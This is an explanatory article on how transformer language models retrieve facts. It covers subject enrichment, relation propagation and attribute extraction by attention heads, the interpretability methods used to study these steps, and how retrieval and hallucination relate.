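# Lookback attention and attribute extraction in language models: how facts are retrieved and how retrieval fails

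## What does it mean for a language model to look back?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given "Beats Music is owned by", it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and a model that learned the relevant fact in training gives "Apple" a high probability. The word "Apple" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The model also has to carry information from "Beats Music" to "by", because it makes its prediction at the end of the prompt and the company's name is at the beginning.

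*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design that most current language models follow. In a transformer, small components called attention heads work at one point in the text and read information stored at earlier points. "Lookback attention" is a descriptive phrase for this process, not the name of a transformer component.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, use the Beats Music prompt as an example and split the fact into a subject (Beats Music), a relation ("is owned by") and an attribute (Apple). Attribute extraction is the step in which attention heads at the end of the prompt read the requested attribute from the subject.

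### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one of the models that Geva and colleagues studied, the name "Pietro Mennea" is four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Both of their models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, choose the next token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. For simplicity, the examples below treat each word as one token.

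The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by looking it up in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used and 28 in GPT-J. Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which researchers call the MLP (for multilayer perceptron). Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on:

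$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the update from attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the update from the MLP. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and layers exchange information only through it. What one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token of the prompt into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

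The MLP processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the original design, negative numbers become zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The MLP at "Music" can therefore add a lot of information to the vector at "Music", including facts about the company that training stored in those matrices, but it has no access to the vectors at "owned" or "by".

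A transformer can use earlier words in a prediction only because attention moves information from their positions to the current one. Without attention, the vector at "by" would depend only on the word "by", and the model would make the same prediction after "Beats Music is owned by" as after "a novel by". Elhage and colleagues analyse an extreme case, a transformer with no layers, and find that the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

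The causal mask lets each token read only from itself and earlier tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that the final position is therefore the only one with access to the whole prompt, which makes it the natural place to look for any computation that needs both the subject and the relation. The mask also means that the vectors at "Beats" and "Music" are the same whether the text continues "is owned by" or "was founded in", so what the model stores at the subject cannot depend on which relation follows. Within the subject, only the last token, "Music", can combine information from the whole name.

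"Back" refers to position in the text, not to time, because a model processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, one layer after another. An attention head in layer 20 at the token "by" reads the vector that layer 19 produced at the earlier token "Music". That vector may hold much more than the word's spelling, so looking back is different from rereading.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

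Each attention head derives three smaller vectors from the residual stream: a query at the token doing the reading, and a key and a value at every token it is allowed to read. Vaswani and colleagues give the calculation in one line:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The head multiplies its query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per token. Keys with more entries tend to produce larger scores, and very large scores make softmax put almost all the attention on one token, which slows down training. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ counteracts this. The causal mask then sets the score of every later token to minus infinity. Softmax raises $e$ (about 2.72) to the power of each score and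 divides each result by the total, so the final values are positive and add up to one. These are the attention weights, which are different from the weights the model learns in training.

To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses an attention head at "by" that can read only three tokens. All the numbers are invented, and the scores have already been divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value |
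|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 3 | 0.84 | (10, 0) |
| owned | 1 | 0.11 | (0, 10) |
| by | 0 | 0.04 | (0, −10) |

Raising $e$ to the three scores gives 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which total 23.8. Dividing each by the total gives the attention weights (they fall slightly short of one because of rounding). The head's output is the weighted sum of the three values:

$$0.84 \times (10, 0) + 0.11 \times (0, 10) + 0.04 \times (0, -10) \approx (8.4,\ 0.7)$$

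The head has read mostly from "Music". If the first number counts in favour of "Apple", the head has carried strong support for "Apple" to the position where the model predicts. A real model has one more matrix, the output matrix, which turns the result into a vector of the right length before the head adds it to the residual stream.

If we change the value at "Music" to (−10, 0) and leave everything else alone, the output becomes (−8.4, 0.7), and the head pushes the prediction away from "Apple" as strongly as it pushed toward it before. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so they can't show on their own which way the head pushes.

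Elhage and colleagues separate each attention head into two circuits. The query and key matrices combine into a query-key (QK) circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices combine into an output-value (OV) circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions and what effect the copied information has. Researchers can study the OV circuit by itself by freezing the attention weights from one run.

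Because the query-key and output-value circuits are separate, a head can make a kind of error that Elhage and colleagues often found in very small trained transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs. Suppose one head reads from "keep" and helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key circuit can link "keep" with "in" and with "at", and its output-value circuit can link "keep" with "mind" and with "bay", but the head can't tie "in" to "mind" specifically. So it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

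Larger models can get around this because heads in later layers can use the output of heads in earlier ones. An early head at "by" can add information from "owned" to the vector there. A later head at "by" makes its query from the updated vector, so the query can reflect the relation as well as the word "by". Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition. It explains how a head at a preposition can attend to something as specific as an owner.

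### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

In the Beats Music example, the earlier tokens only name the subject, and the model's weights supply the attribute. A prompt can also state the attribute outright. Suppose a prompt tells a made-up story in which a firm named Northgate buys Beats Music, then asks who owns Beats Music in the story. The model has to find the answer, "Northgate", among the earlier tokens, because training could not have supplied it. In both cases, attention carries information to the final position.

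The two cases produce different errors. A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world that a model produces when it answers from its weights, such as naming Sony as the owner of Beats Music when the prompt contains no passage. A contextual hallucination is a statement that the supplied text contradicts or does not support. If the model reads the Northgate story and still answers "Apple", its answer is true of the real company but is still a contextual hallucination. A model that repeats an error in its source says something false, but neither label fits, since the answer agrees with the text and did not come from the weights.

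*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model can get facts wrong even when the prompt contains them. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a fairly small model from 2023, summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions. GPT-4o, a larger model, rated 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers as correct. On a sample of 70 summaries, its ratings agreed with those of human annotators 97% of the time. These results come from one old model, so we can't infer much from them about the error rates of current models.

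"Lookback" has three meanings in this field. In the general sense, a head at a later token reads information stored at an earlier one. For example, *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examines heads that attend from the end of a prompt to its subject. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, use "lookback mechanism" for a more specific pattern, in which a pointer at a later token matches an address at an earlier token and attention fetches the information stored beside that address. The "lookback ratio" of Chuang and colleagues is one head's average attention per token of the source text, divided by the sum of that average and the head's average attention per newly generated token.

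*What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) uses "lookback ratio" for a different quantity, the share of a token's attention that goes to all earlier tokens together. This ratio doesn't separate attention to the source text from attention to the model's own output, so results for one ratio don't apply to the other.

### How researchers study retrieval

Attention weights are the easiest evidence to obtain, but they are weak evidence because, as in the invented example, they show which tokens a head attends to but not what it copies from them. Llama-2-7B-Chat also has 1,024 heads, whose weights must somehow be combined. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Mądry (2025) note in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that simple methods, such as averaging the weights over all heads, have proved unreliable for estimating how much an earlier token influences the output. Removing the token and measuring what changes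 is an alternative that takes more computation. Attention weights can still be useful for prediction, but a correlation between low attention and false answers would not show whether one causes the other.

To test whether attention to a position causes a prediction, researchers interfere with the model while it runs. In attention knockout, Geva and colleagues' method, they block one position from attending to another in chosen layers by setting the relevant scores to minus infinity, then check whether the prediction gets worse. If blocking "by" from reading "Music" makes "Apple" much less probable, the model was relying on that connection in those layers. But blocking a connection also changes the other attention weights, because they must still add up to one. In the invented example, blocking "Music" raises the weights on "owned" and "by" to 0.73 and 0.27. The head's output changes to about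 (0, 4.6), so it loses its support for "Apple" and also writes far more of something else. A knockout that has no effect doesn't prove that the connection was unused, since two heads may do the same job and the second can cover for the loss of the first.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with a vector from another run. A researcher might run the model on "YouTube is owned by", save the vector at "YouTube" from a middle layer, and insert it at "Music" while the model processes "Beats Music is owned by". If the answer changes from "Apple" to "Google", the inserted vector carried information that determines the answer. Prakash and colleagues call the same operation an interchange intervention. Patching complements knockout. Geva and colleagues explain that knockout tests where critical information travels, while causal tracing, a form of patching that restores saved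 vectors in a run on damaged input, tests where that information is located.

The logit lens, proposed in 2020 by a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist, converts vectors from a model's intermediate layers into token scores. The model normally applies this conversion only to its last-layer vectors. If the vector at "Music" yields "Apple" and "headphones" among its top tokens, it contains information related to those words. But the model may never use that information, and it may use other information that the lens doesn't reveal.

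Direct logit attribution applies the same conversion to the output of a single layer or head. Since the final vector is a sum of updates, we can measure how much each update raised or lowered the score of "Apple". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives the method from that sum. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the updates add up to the prediction, given the final rescaling. But the method measures only each update's direct effect on the score. If a head writes information that a later MLP turns into "Apple", the method attributes the increase to the MLP, and we need an intervention to discover that the head mattered.

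A different problem is that a vector with thousands of numbers mixes many kinds of information. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned collection. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers usually name it after the texts in which it is active, for example "names of companies". This label only describes a correlation, so researchers need to switch the latent off or turn it up to find out whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

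Turning it up is a form of steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the model's internal vectors while it runs and observe how its behaviour changes. This shows that the added direction caused the change. It is weaker evidence about how the model works without intervention, because a large enough addition can move the vectors to values that no ordinary prompt would produce.

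## How does a model recall an attribute of a familiar subject?

According to Geva and colleagues, a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" in three steps. In the first, subject enrichment, early and middle layers add many facts about Beats Music to the representation of "Music", the subject's last token. Meanwhile, attention heads at "by" pick up the relation from "is owned". In the last step, attribute extraction, heads in the upper layers look back from "by" to "Music" and retrieve the owner, "Apple". Here, "look back" has its general sense of attending to an earlier token.

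The prompts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, from 2019) and 1,199 for GPT-J (6 billion, from 2021). They checked only the first token of each answer, so "Wash" was enough for "Washington". Both models are old and very small by 2026 standards.

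### Loading facts onto the subject

Because of the causal mask, the vector at "Music" can't depend on the relation that follows. To use that vector for questions about owners, founders and products, the model has to put a range of facts in it and select the relevant one later.

Geva and colleagues inspected these vectors with the logit lens. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the vector at the end of "Iron Man" gave high scores to "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". At layer 22 of GPT-J, the vector for the American football player Joe Montana gave high scores to "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

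To measure this over many subjects, they defined an attributes rate. For each subject they searched Wikipedia for 100 paragraphs, kept those that contained the subject's name, split them into tokens, and threw out common words and very short tokens. This left about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2. The attributes rate is the share of a vector's 50 top-scoring tokens that appear among the candidates:

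$$\text{attributes rate} = \frac{|T_{50} \cap A_s|}{50}$$

$T_{50}$ is the set of top tokens and $A_s$ the set of candidates for subject $s$. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the first subject token, the token after the subject or the final position. Fifty tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would have a rate of about 2%. The measure can overcount attributes, since a word can share a paragraph with Beats Music without being an attribute of it, but overcounting can't easily explain why the rate is so much higher at the last subject token than at the other positions.

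Some of these associations are present before the first layer runs. The average of the starting vectors of a subject's tokens had an attributes rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. The rest has to come from the layers. Geva and colleagues cancelled the updates that either the MLPs or the attention heads made to the last subject token over ten consecutive layers, then measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Cancelling the early MLP updates reduced the rate by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. Among the MLP updates, they found one strong contribution to "Beats Music" in layer 20 whose top tokens include "Apple", "iPod", "cloud" and "software". They picked such examples by hand and did not count how common they are.

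Meng and colleagues had arrived at the same token a year earlier by a different method, causal tracing. They run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run the model predicts "Seattle", and they save all its internal vectors. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the subject's tokens before the first layer, which usually costs the model the answer. The third run has the same noise, but they put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model carry on from there. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability that it recovers:

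$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the single vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. When Meng and colleagues restored only an MLP's contribution at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

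Meng and colleagues strengthened the case for the MLPs with a further test. They restored a clean vector at a token but held the later MLPs at that token in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, while those from higher layers kept most of their effect. We would expect this if the low-layer vector holds little more than the subject's name, and the MLPs must turn that name into facts before the model can use it to answer.

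Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues place the facts in a wider range of layers, including the early MLPs. Meng and colleagues also tried to write new facts into a single MLP layer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% when they reworded the question.

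That editing result is weaker evidence about where the fact is stored than it looks, because an edit could add a new association that outweighs the old one, wherever the old one is stored. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a set of course notes, describes later work in which researchers changed a fact by editing weights outside the location that causal tracing had identified.

### How "Beats" and "Music" become one subject

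The word "Music" alone has little to do with Apple, so attention has to combine "Beats" and "Music" at one position before any MLP can look up the company.

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, studied this stage closely in a narrow setting. The researchers asked Pythia 2.8B, an open model from 2023, which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The answer was always baseball, basketball or American football. Attention heads in the first two layers copy the earlier tokens of the name onto its last token. For athletes with two-token names, the team could replace this whole stage with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last name, with a modest loss of accuracy. The two vectors come from different tables, so "Duncan" has one vector as a first name and another as a surname.

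A sum of this kind identifies the tokens in the name but predicts the sport poorly, because the sport depends on the combination of tokens. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 look up the sport from that combination. By layer 6, a simple linear classifier could read the sport from the final token of the name with about 90% accuracy.

To remove what this picture treats as unnecessary, Google DeepMind's team then gave the model only the athlete's name, without the question, and replaced the output of every attention head from layer 2 onwards with its average. The reduced circuit still reached 85% accuracy by layer 6, and up to 94% with more MLP layers. So for these athletes, the lookup needs hardly any context or attention once the name is in one place. This fits the small role Geva and colleagues found for attention in enrichment. Some attention is still necessary, because the MLPs have no useful input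 until the first heads have merged the name.

The team never worked out how the five MLPs perform the lookup. They could describe its inputs and outputs but found no readable intermediate steps. They studied only one kind of fact in one model, and an athlete's sport may be easier to look up than a company's owner.

### The relation reaches the final position first

To find out when each piece of information reaches "by", Geva and colleagues applied attention knockout to the final position. They used a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the network.

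Blocking attention from the final position to the subject's tokens had the largest effect in the middle and upper layers, where it lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered that probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the subject information does. Geva and colleagues found the same order whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first.

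They also blocked every subject token except one. Leaving only the last subject token unblocked usually preserved the prediction, while leaving only an earlier one typically reduced its probability by 50% to 100%. Almost all the information the final position uses from "Beats Music" is at "Music".

For the Beats Music prompt, gradients give an estimate of how much each token's vector contributes to "Apple" at each layer. The vector at "owned" matters in the first few layers and then hardly at all, apparently because its information has already reached the final position. Over the whole dataset, the subject's vectors stay relevant until about two thirds of the way through the network.

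The 60% figure partly reflects an effect unrelated to the subject. In GPT-style models, blocking the first token of a prompt hurts the prediction no matter what that token is, and in "Beats Music is owned by" the first token is part of the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token open, the drop from blocking the subject was at most 40%. The drop from blocking the relation also shrank, from about 20% to under 5% in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J. The effects for relation and subject still peaked at different layers, so the order of arrival is better supported than the size of the effects.

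### Picking out one attribute

In the upper layers, the vector at "by" reflects that the next words should name an owner, and the vector at "Music" holds many facts about a streaming service. Geva and colleagues proposed that the attention heads at "by" fetch the specific attribute in these layers, not just general information about the subject.

They tested this by applying the logit lens to each update that attention adds at the final position. They counted an extraction event when the update's top token matched the token the model predicts. For example, if the attention update at "by" in some layer has "Apple" as its top token, and the model answers "Apple", that layer has extracted the attribute. They counted events for the MLPs at the final position in the same way.

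| Share of prompts with at least one extraction event | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, all non-subject tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| MLPs, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41% |

Both models recall attributes mainly through attention, which depends on both the subject and the rest of the prompt. But about a third of GPT-2's correct answers involved no attention event. In those cases, several heads or layers may each supply part of the answer without any single update ranking it first. *Summing Up the Facts* similarly reports that several independent mechanisms add up to the right attribute.

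Events still occurred in 30% of prompts when GPT-2's final position couldn't attend to the subject. Some of these may be guesses from the relation alone. Others may depend on the tokens in between, because "owned" can attend to "Music", and "by" can then attend to "owned".

The heads do more than pass along whatever is already on top. In each extraction event, Geva and colleagues looked up where the attribute ranked in the subject's own vector. The average rank was 999.5, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. This means the subject's vector already favoured the attribute over the great majority of tokens, but typically left hundreds of others ahead of it, and the heads moved it to first place. (An average like this can hide a wide spread, with some attributes near the top and others far down.)

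Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the heads subject vectors from early layers instead of the enriched ones, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Using early vectors for the other tokens lowered it less. In the test on non-subject tokens, a single layer of processing raised the extraction rate from 0.05 to 0.59, so the relation words are ready for use much sooner than the subject is.

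Some attention heads appear to encode facts in their own weights, rather than only copying facts that the MLPs have looked up. Geva and colleagues used each head's value and output matrices to work out which tokens it would promote after reading a given token. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that ranked the attribute among its top ten tokens for some part of the subject's name. One head in GPT-2, for example, links "iPod" with "Apple". The mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and a few of these heads each encoded hundreds of associations.

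So attention heads seem to store some facts themselves, but the percentages are hard to interpret. The calculation feeds each head a token's starting vector, while in a real run the head receives the enriched vector, which can be very different. The count will therefore miss some mappings that the model uses and may include some that it never uses.

### One matrix per relation

When its attention weights are fixed, an attention head multiplies the vector it reads by a matrix. If heads do the extraction, the step from an enriched subject to its attribute should therefore be close to linear, and the same matrix should work for every subject of a given relation.

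Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. Take the relation "plays the instrument". Let $s$ be the vector at the last token of "Miles Davis" in some middle layer. The model turns $s$ into a final vector from which it predicts "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues approximate everything in between by

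$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. $W$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each entry of the final vector for a small change in each entry of $s$, averaged over eight example subjects. For each example, there is a constant that makes the approximation exact, and $b$ is the average of these constants. $W$ tends to underestimate the size of changes because of the model's rescaling steps, and $\beta$, a number greater than one, corrects for this.

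They then apply the formula to new subjects and measure its faithfulness, the share of subjects for which it gives the same first token as the full model. For 48% of the relations, the formula matches the model on a majority of subjects. It does much worse when they apply it to the subject's starting vector, so the formula also relies on enrichment.

A formula can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them, so Hernandez and colleagues tested whether they could use the formula to change the model's answers. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, as it does for Cat Stevens, they used the inverse of $W$ to calculate what to add to Davis's vector so that the formula would yield "guitar". They added it and let the model continue. On the relations they plotted in detail, these edits changed the model's answer about as often as swapping in the other subject's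 whole vector did. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction that $W$ identifies.

No linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness for the chief executives of companies, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. The relations with the worst results tend to have names of people or companies as answers. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode them all linearly at one layer. The answer in the Beats Music example is also a company, so we shouldn't assume that one matrix can turn "Music" into "Apple".

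The athlete study is the clearest example of a linear readout. Google DeepMind's team combined the value and output matrices of a single head in layer 16 of Pythia with the model's final conversion into token scores. They used the result to classify each athlete's sport, out of three, from the last name token. They tested only athletes whose sport the full model got right, and the classifier was correct for 98% of them.

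Hernandez and colleagues also used their formula to read attributes that a model does not state. They gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then ask for the capital again. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in only 2% of cases, while the formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54%. Enrichment can thus succeed even when the model's answer is wrong, so a wrong answer alone does not show where the error arose.

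### How far the evidence reaches

Several of these results depend on the logit lens, which assumes that middle-layer vectors encode information the same way last-layer vectors do. Geva and colleagues accept that this is only roughly true, and least true in early layers. The attributes rate could in principle rise through the network merely because the lens gets more accurate. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the rate starts low at the embeddings and keeps rising in the last few layers, where the lens works well. The sublayer knockouts also give some evidence against it, because cancelling the early MLPs lowers the rate at a fixed late layer, and the accuracy of the lens at that layer can't account for the difference. The causal tracing of Meng and colleagues doesn't use the lens.

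Knockout has a different weakness. If information moved from "Music" to "by" in layer 10, blocking the connection in layer 20 does not remove it. Geva and colleagues block several layers at once to reduce this problem, but a window of nine layers in a 48-layer model leaves the connection open in the other 39. When the probability stays high after a knockout, the information may have arrived earlier or through another token.

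The most serious limitation for the study of hallucination is that Geva and colleagues analysed only correct answers, and the other studies built their main tests around correct answers too. In the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, GPT-J answered 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples correctly, so testing only correct answers excludes more than half. The three steps therefore describe successful recall. We can't tell from them whether a wrong answer comes from poor enrichment, a misread relation or a failed extraction, or what information a model adds to its representation of a subject that it has barely seen in training.

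Keeping only correct answers doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the facts. With three sports to choose from, random guessing will be right about a third of the time. To reduce the number of lucky guesses, Google DeepMind's team required the model to give the correct sport a probability above 50%, but this can't rule them out.

### Newer models

Later studies have retested parts of this account on more recent models. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Qwen3 8B (2025) on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each, again using only prompts the model answered correctly. They froze the subject's vectors at one layer, so that every later layer received the same ones, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32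 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, though some facts took until layer 15 or 20. The finding that enrichment happens in the early-to-middle layers therefore holds up in both models, and enrichment for a single requested fact can finish very early.

A single layer was usually not enough to recall a fact. Recalling a typical fact took about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, sometimes with gaps between them, and Hochman and colleagues also found backup routes through other layers. They suggest that an edit works when it changes a stage that the subject's vector has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there, which may explain the puzzle about editing.

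One of their results fits the three steps less well. They gave the model the finished subject vector in all later layers but filled the earlier layers with vectors from a different subject. This should do no harm if other tokens read the subject only after enrichment has finished, but Llama missed the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Other tokens evidently read the subject during enrichment, so the steps overlap.

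MLPs and attention may not play the same roles in every model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based models, attention in the earliest layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2. Hochman and colleagues' experiments can't settle the question, because they treat each layer's attention and MLP as one unit. Early attention may matter so much in the Qwen-based models because it merges the tokens of a name, but that is speculation.

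Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, studied the final position, where the answer forms. They asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and took the difference between the final-position vectors for Kenya and China. They removed the part of this difference that encodes continents and treated the rest as a direction encoding which country the question is about. Then they flipped the Kenya vector to China's side along that direction. This changed the answer and also the continent information that later layers produced, at a stage when that information was still forming.

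This fits the idea that the final position holds a request before it holds an answer. The request here identifies the country, though, while the query that Geva and colleagues describe carries the relation. Wei and colleagues ran a related test on three model families, with two countries in the prompt, and got mixed results. In Gemma, the effects of the request and the answer partly overlapped in the middle layers. In Llama, they found no sustained range of layers where the request had an effect by their criteria.

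In all of these experiments, the model produces the next token directly from the prompt in a single pass. Reasoning models write out intermediate text first, and *Thinking to Recall* (2026) examines how this helps them recall facts. The reasoning text rarely contains a multi-step deduction and more often lists candidate answers and related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled answers considerably better when given the related facts extracted from this text than when given dummy text, even with reasoning switched off. The three-step account doesn't cover this effect because it starts from a fixed prompt. Once a model has written down a related fact, heads at later tokens can read from it as well as from the subject.

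## Is the answer extracted by one head or assembled from many parts?

In the three-step account, the final position holds a request for one attribute, and attention heads in the upper layers fetch that attribute from the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* describes the last step differently. When Pythia 2.8B completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", no single component has to work out that the answer is Italy. Some attention heads look back at "Colosseum" and add support for several things connected with the Colosseum. Others look back at "country" and add support for many countries. Italy comes first because it gets support from both. ("Looking back" has its general sense throughout.)

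### A sum that puts Italy first

Suppose the model has only two relevant heads and three possible answers. The invented numbers below show how much each head adds to each answer's score.

| | Rome | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that reads "Colosseum" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Head that reads "country" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 2 |

On its own, the head that attends to "Colosseum" would make the model answer "Rome", and the head that attends to "country" can't distinguish Italy from Spain. Italy comes first only when the two heads' contributions are added. After softmax, the probabilities are 67% for Italy, 24% for Rome and 9% for Spain.

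If two more heads add the same numbers, the totals double to 6, 8 and 4, and the probability of Italy rises to 87%. The wrong answers' scores rise too, but softmax depends on the gaps between scores, and those have widened. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that training might produce such a mechanism partly because a component that also promotes wrong answers does little harm if other components promote different wrong answers. Adding up several simple contributions may also be easier to learn than a long chain of steps that depend on each other. Both explanations are speculative.

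The paper calls a mechanism additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must each raise the score of the right answer, they must differ in which other answers they raise, and their sum must favour the right answer even when a component alone would not. The second condition rules out a pair of identical heads, which would only make the model more confident.

The model's actual rankings look like a mixture of the two lists. For the Colosseum prompt, Italy came first, Albania second and Rome third. For the Eiffel Tower, the order was France, Belgium, Paris. This suggests that the answer is assembled from many parts, but a model that retrieved one attribute slightly imprecisely might produce similar near misses, so we need to look at the heads themselves.

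### Splitting a head's output by the token it read

Direct logit attribution normally gives one number for a head's effect on the score of "Italy". Since a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads, the researchers could split that number into one part per token:

$$c_h(\text{Italy}) = \sum_j A_{h,j}\,(v_{h,j}W_h)\cdot u_{\text{Italy}}$$

$A_{h,j}$ is the attention weight from the final position to token $j$ in head $h$, $v_{h,j}$ is the value at that token, $W_h$ is the head's output matrix, and $u_{\text{Italy}}$ is the direction that the model's final conversion uses to score "Italy". The formula leaves out the rescaling before that conversion.

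They wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations, and kept only facts for which the right attribute was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens (it was usually the highest). For each relation, they averaged how much each head raised the right answer's score by reading the subject and how much by reading the relation words. They called a head a subject head if the subject's share was more than ten times the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the cutoff of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The definition doesn't use attention weights, but subject heads do attend mostly to the subject and relation heads to the relation.

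Relation heads promote many sports or many countries without favoring the correct one. To check this, the researchers swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes. On average the model did no worse, so these outputs carried little information about the particular athlete. The MLPs at the final position have a similar direct effect. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, their combined output gave the highest scores to "Niger" and "Burk", the beginning of "Burkina Faso".

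A single mixed head can show the same effect as the invented example on a smaller scale. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, one mixed head in layer 23 added 1.23 to "French" and 1.18 to "France" from the subject. From the relation words, it added 0.31 to "French" and 0.42 to "France". The subject's contribution alone was larger for "French", but the head's total output was larger for "France".

Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower the score. As a second test, the researchers removed each group's direct contribution to the final scores and measured the rise in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. They removed only the direct contribution because later layers often compensate when a component is removed entirely.

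| Increase in loss after removing | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is in the country of" | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| "is a product by the company of" | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| "plays the sport of" | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| "has the primary macronutrient of" | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

For countries, removing the relation heads' contribution lowers the typical probability of the right answer from about 60% to about 2%. Every group matters for most relations, but how much each one matters varies a lot. The model barely needs subject heads to name a sport or relation heads to name a macronutrient.

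### Subject heads that misfire

A subject head extracts the same kind of attribute whichever relation the prompt asks about. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball". *Summing Up the Facts* calls this misfiring. It usually does no harm, because "USA" gets support from another subject head and from the relation heads, which promote countries, while "basketball" gets support only from subject heads.

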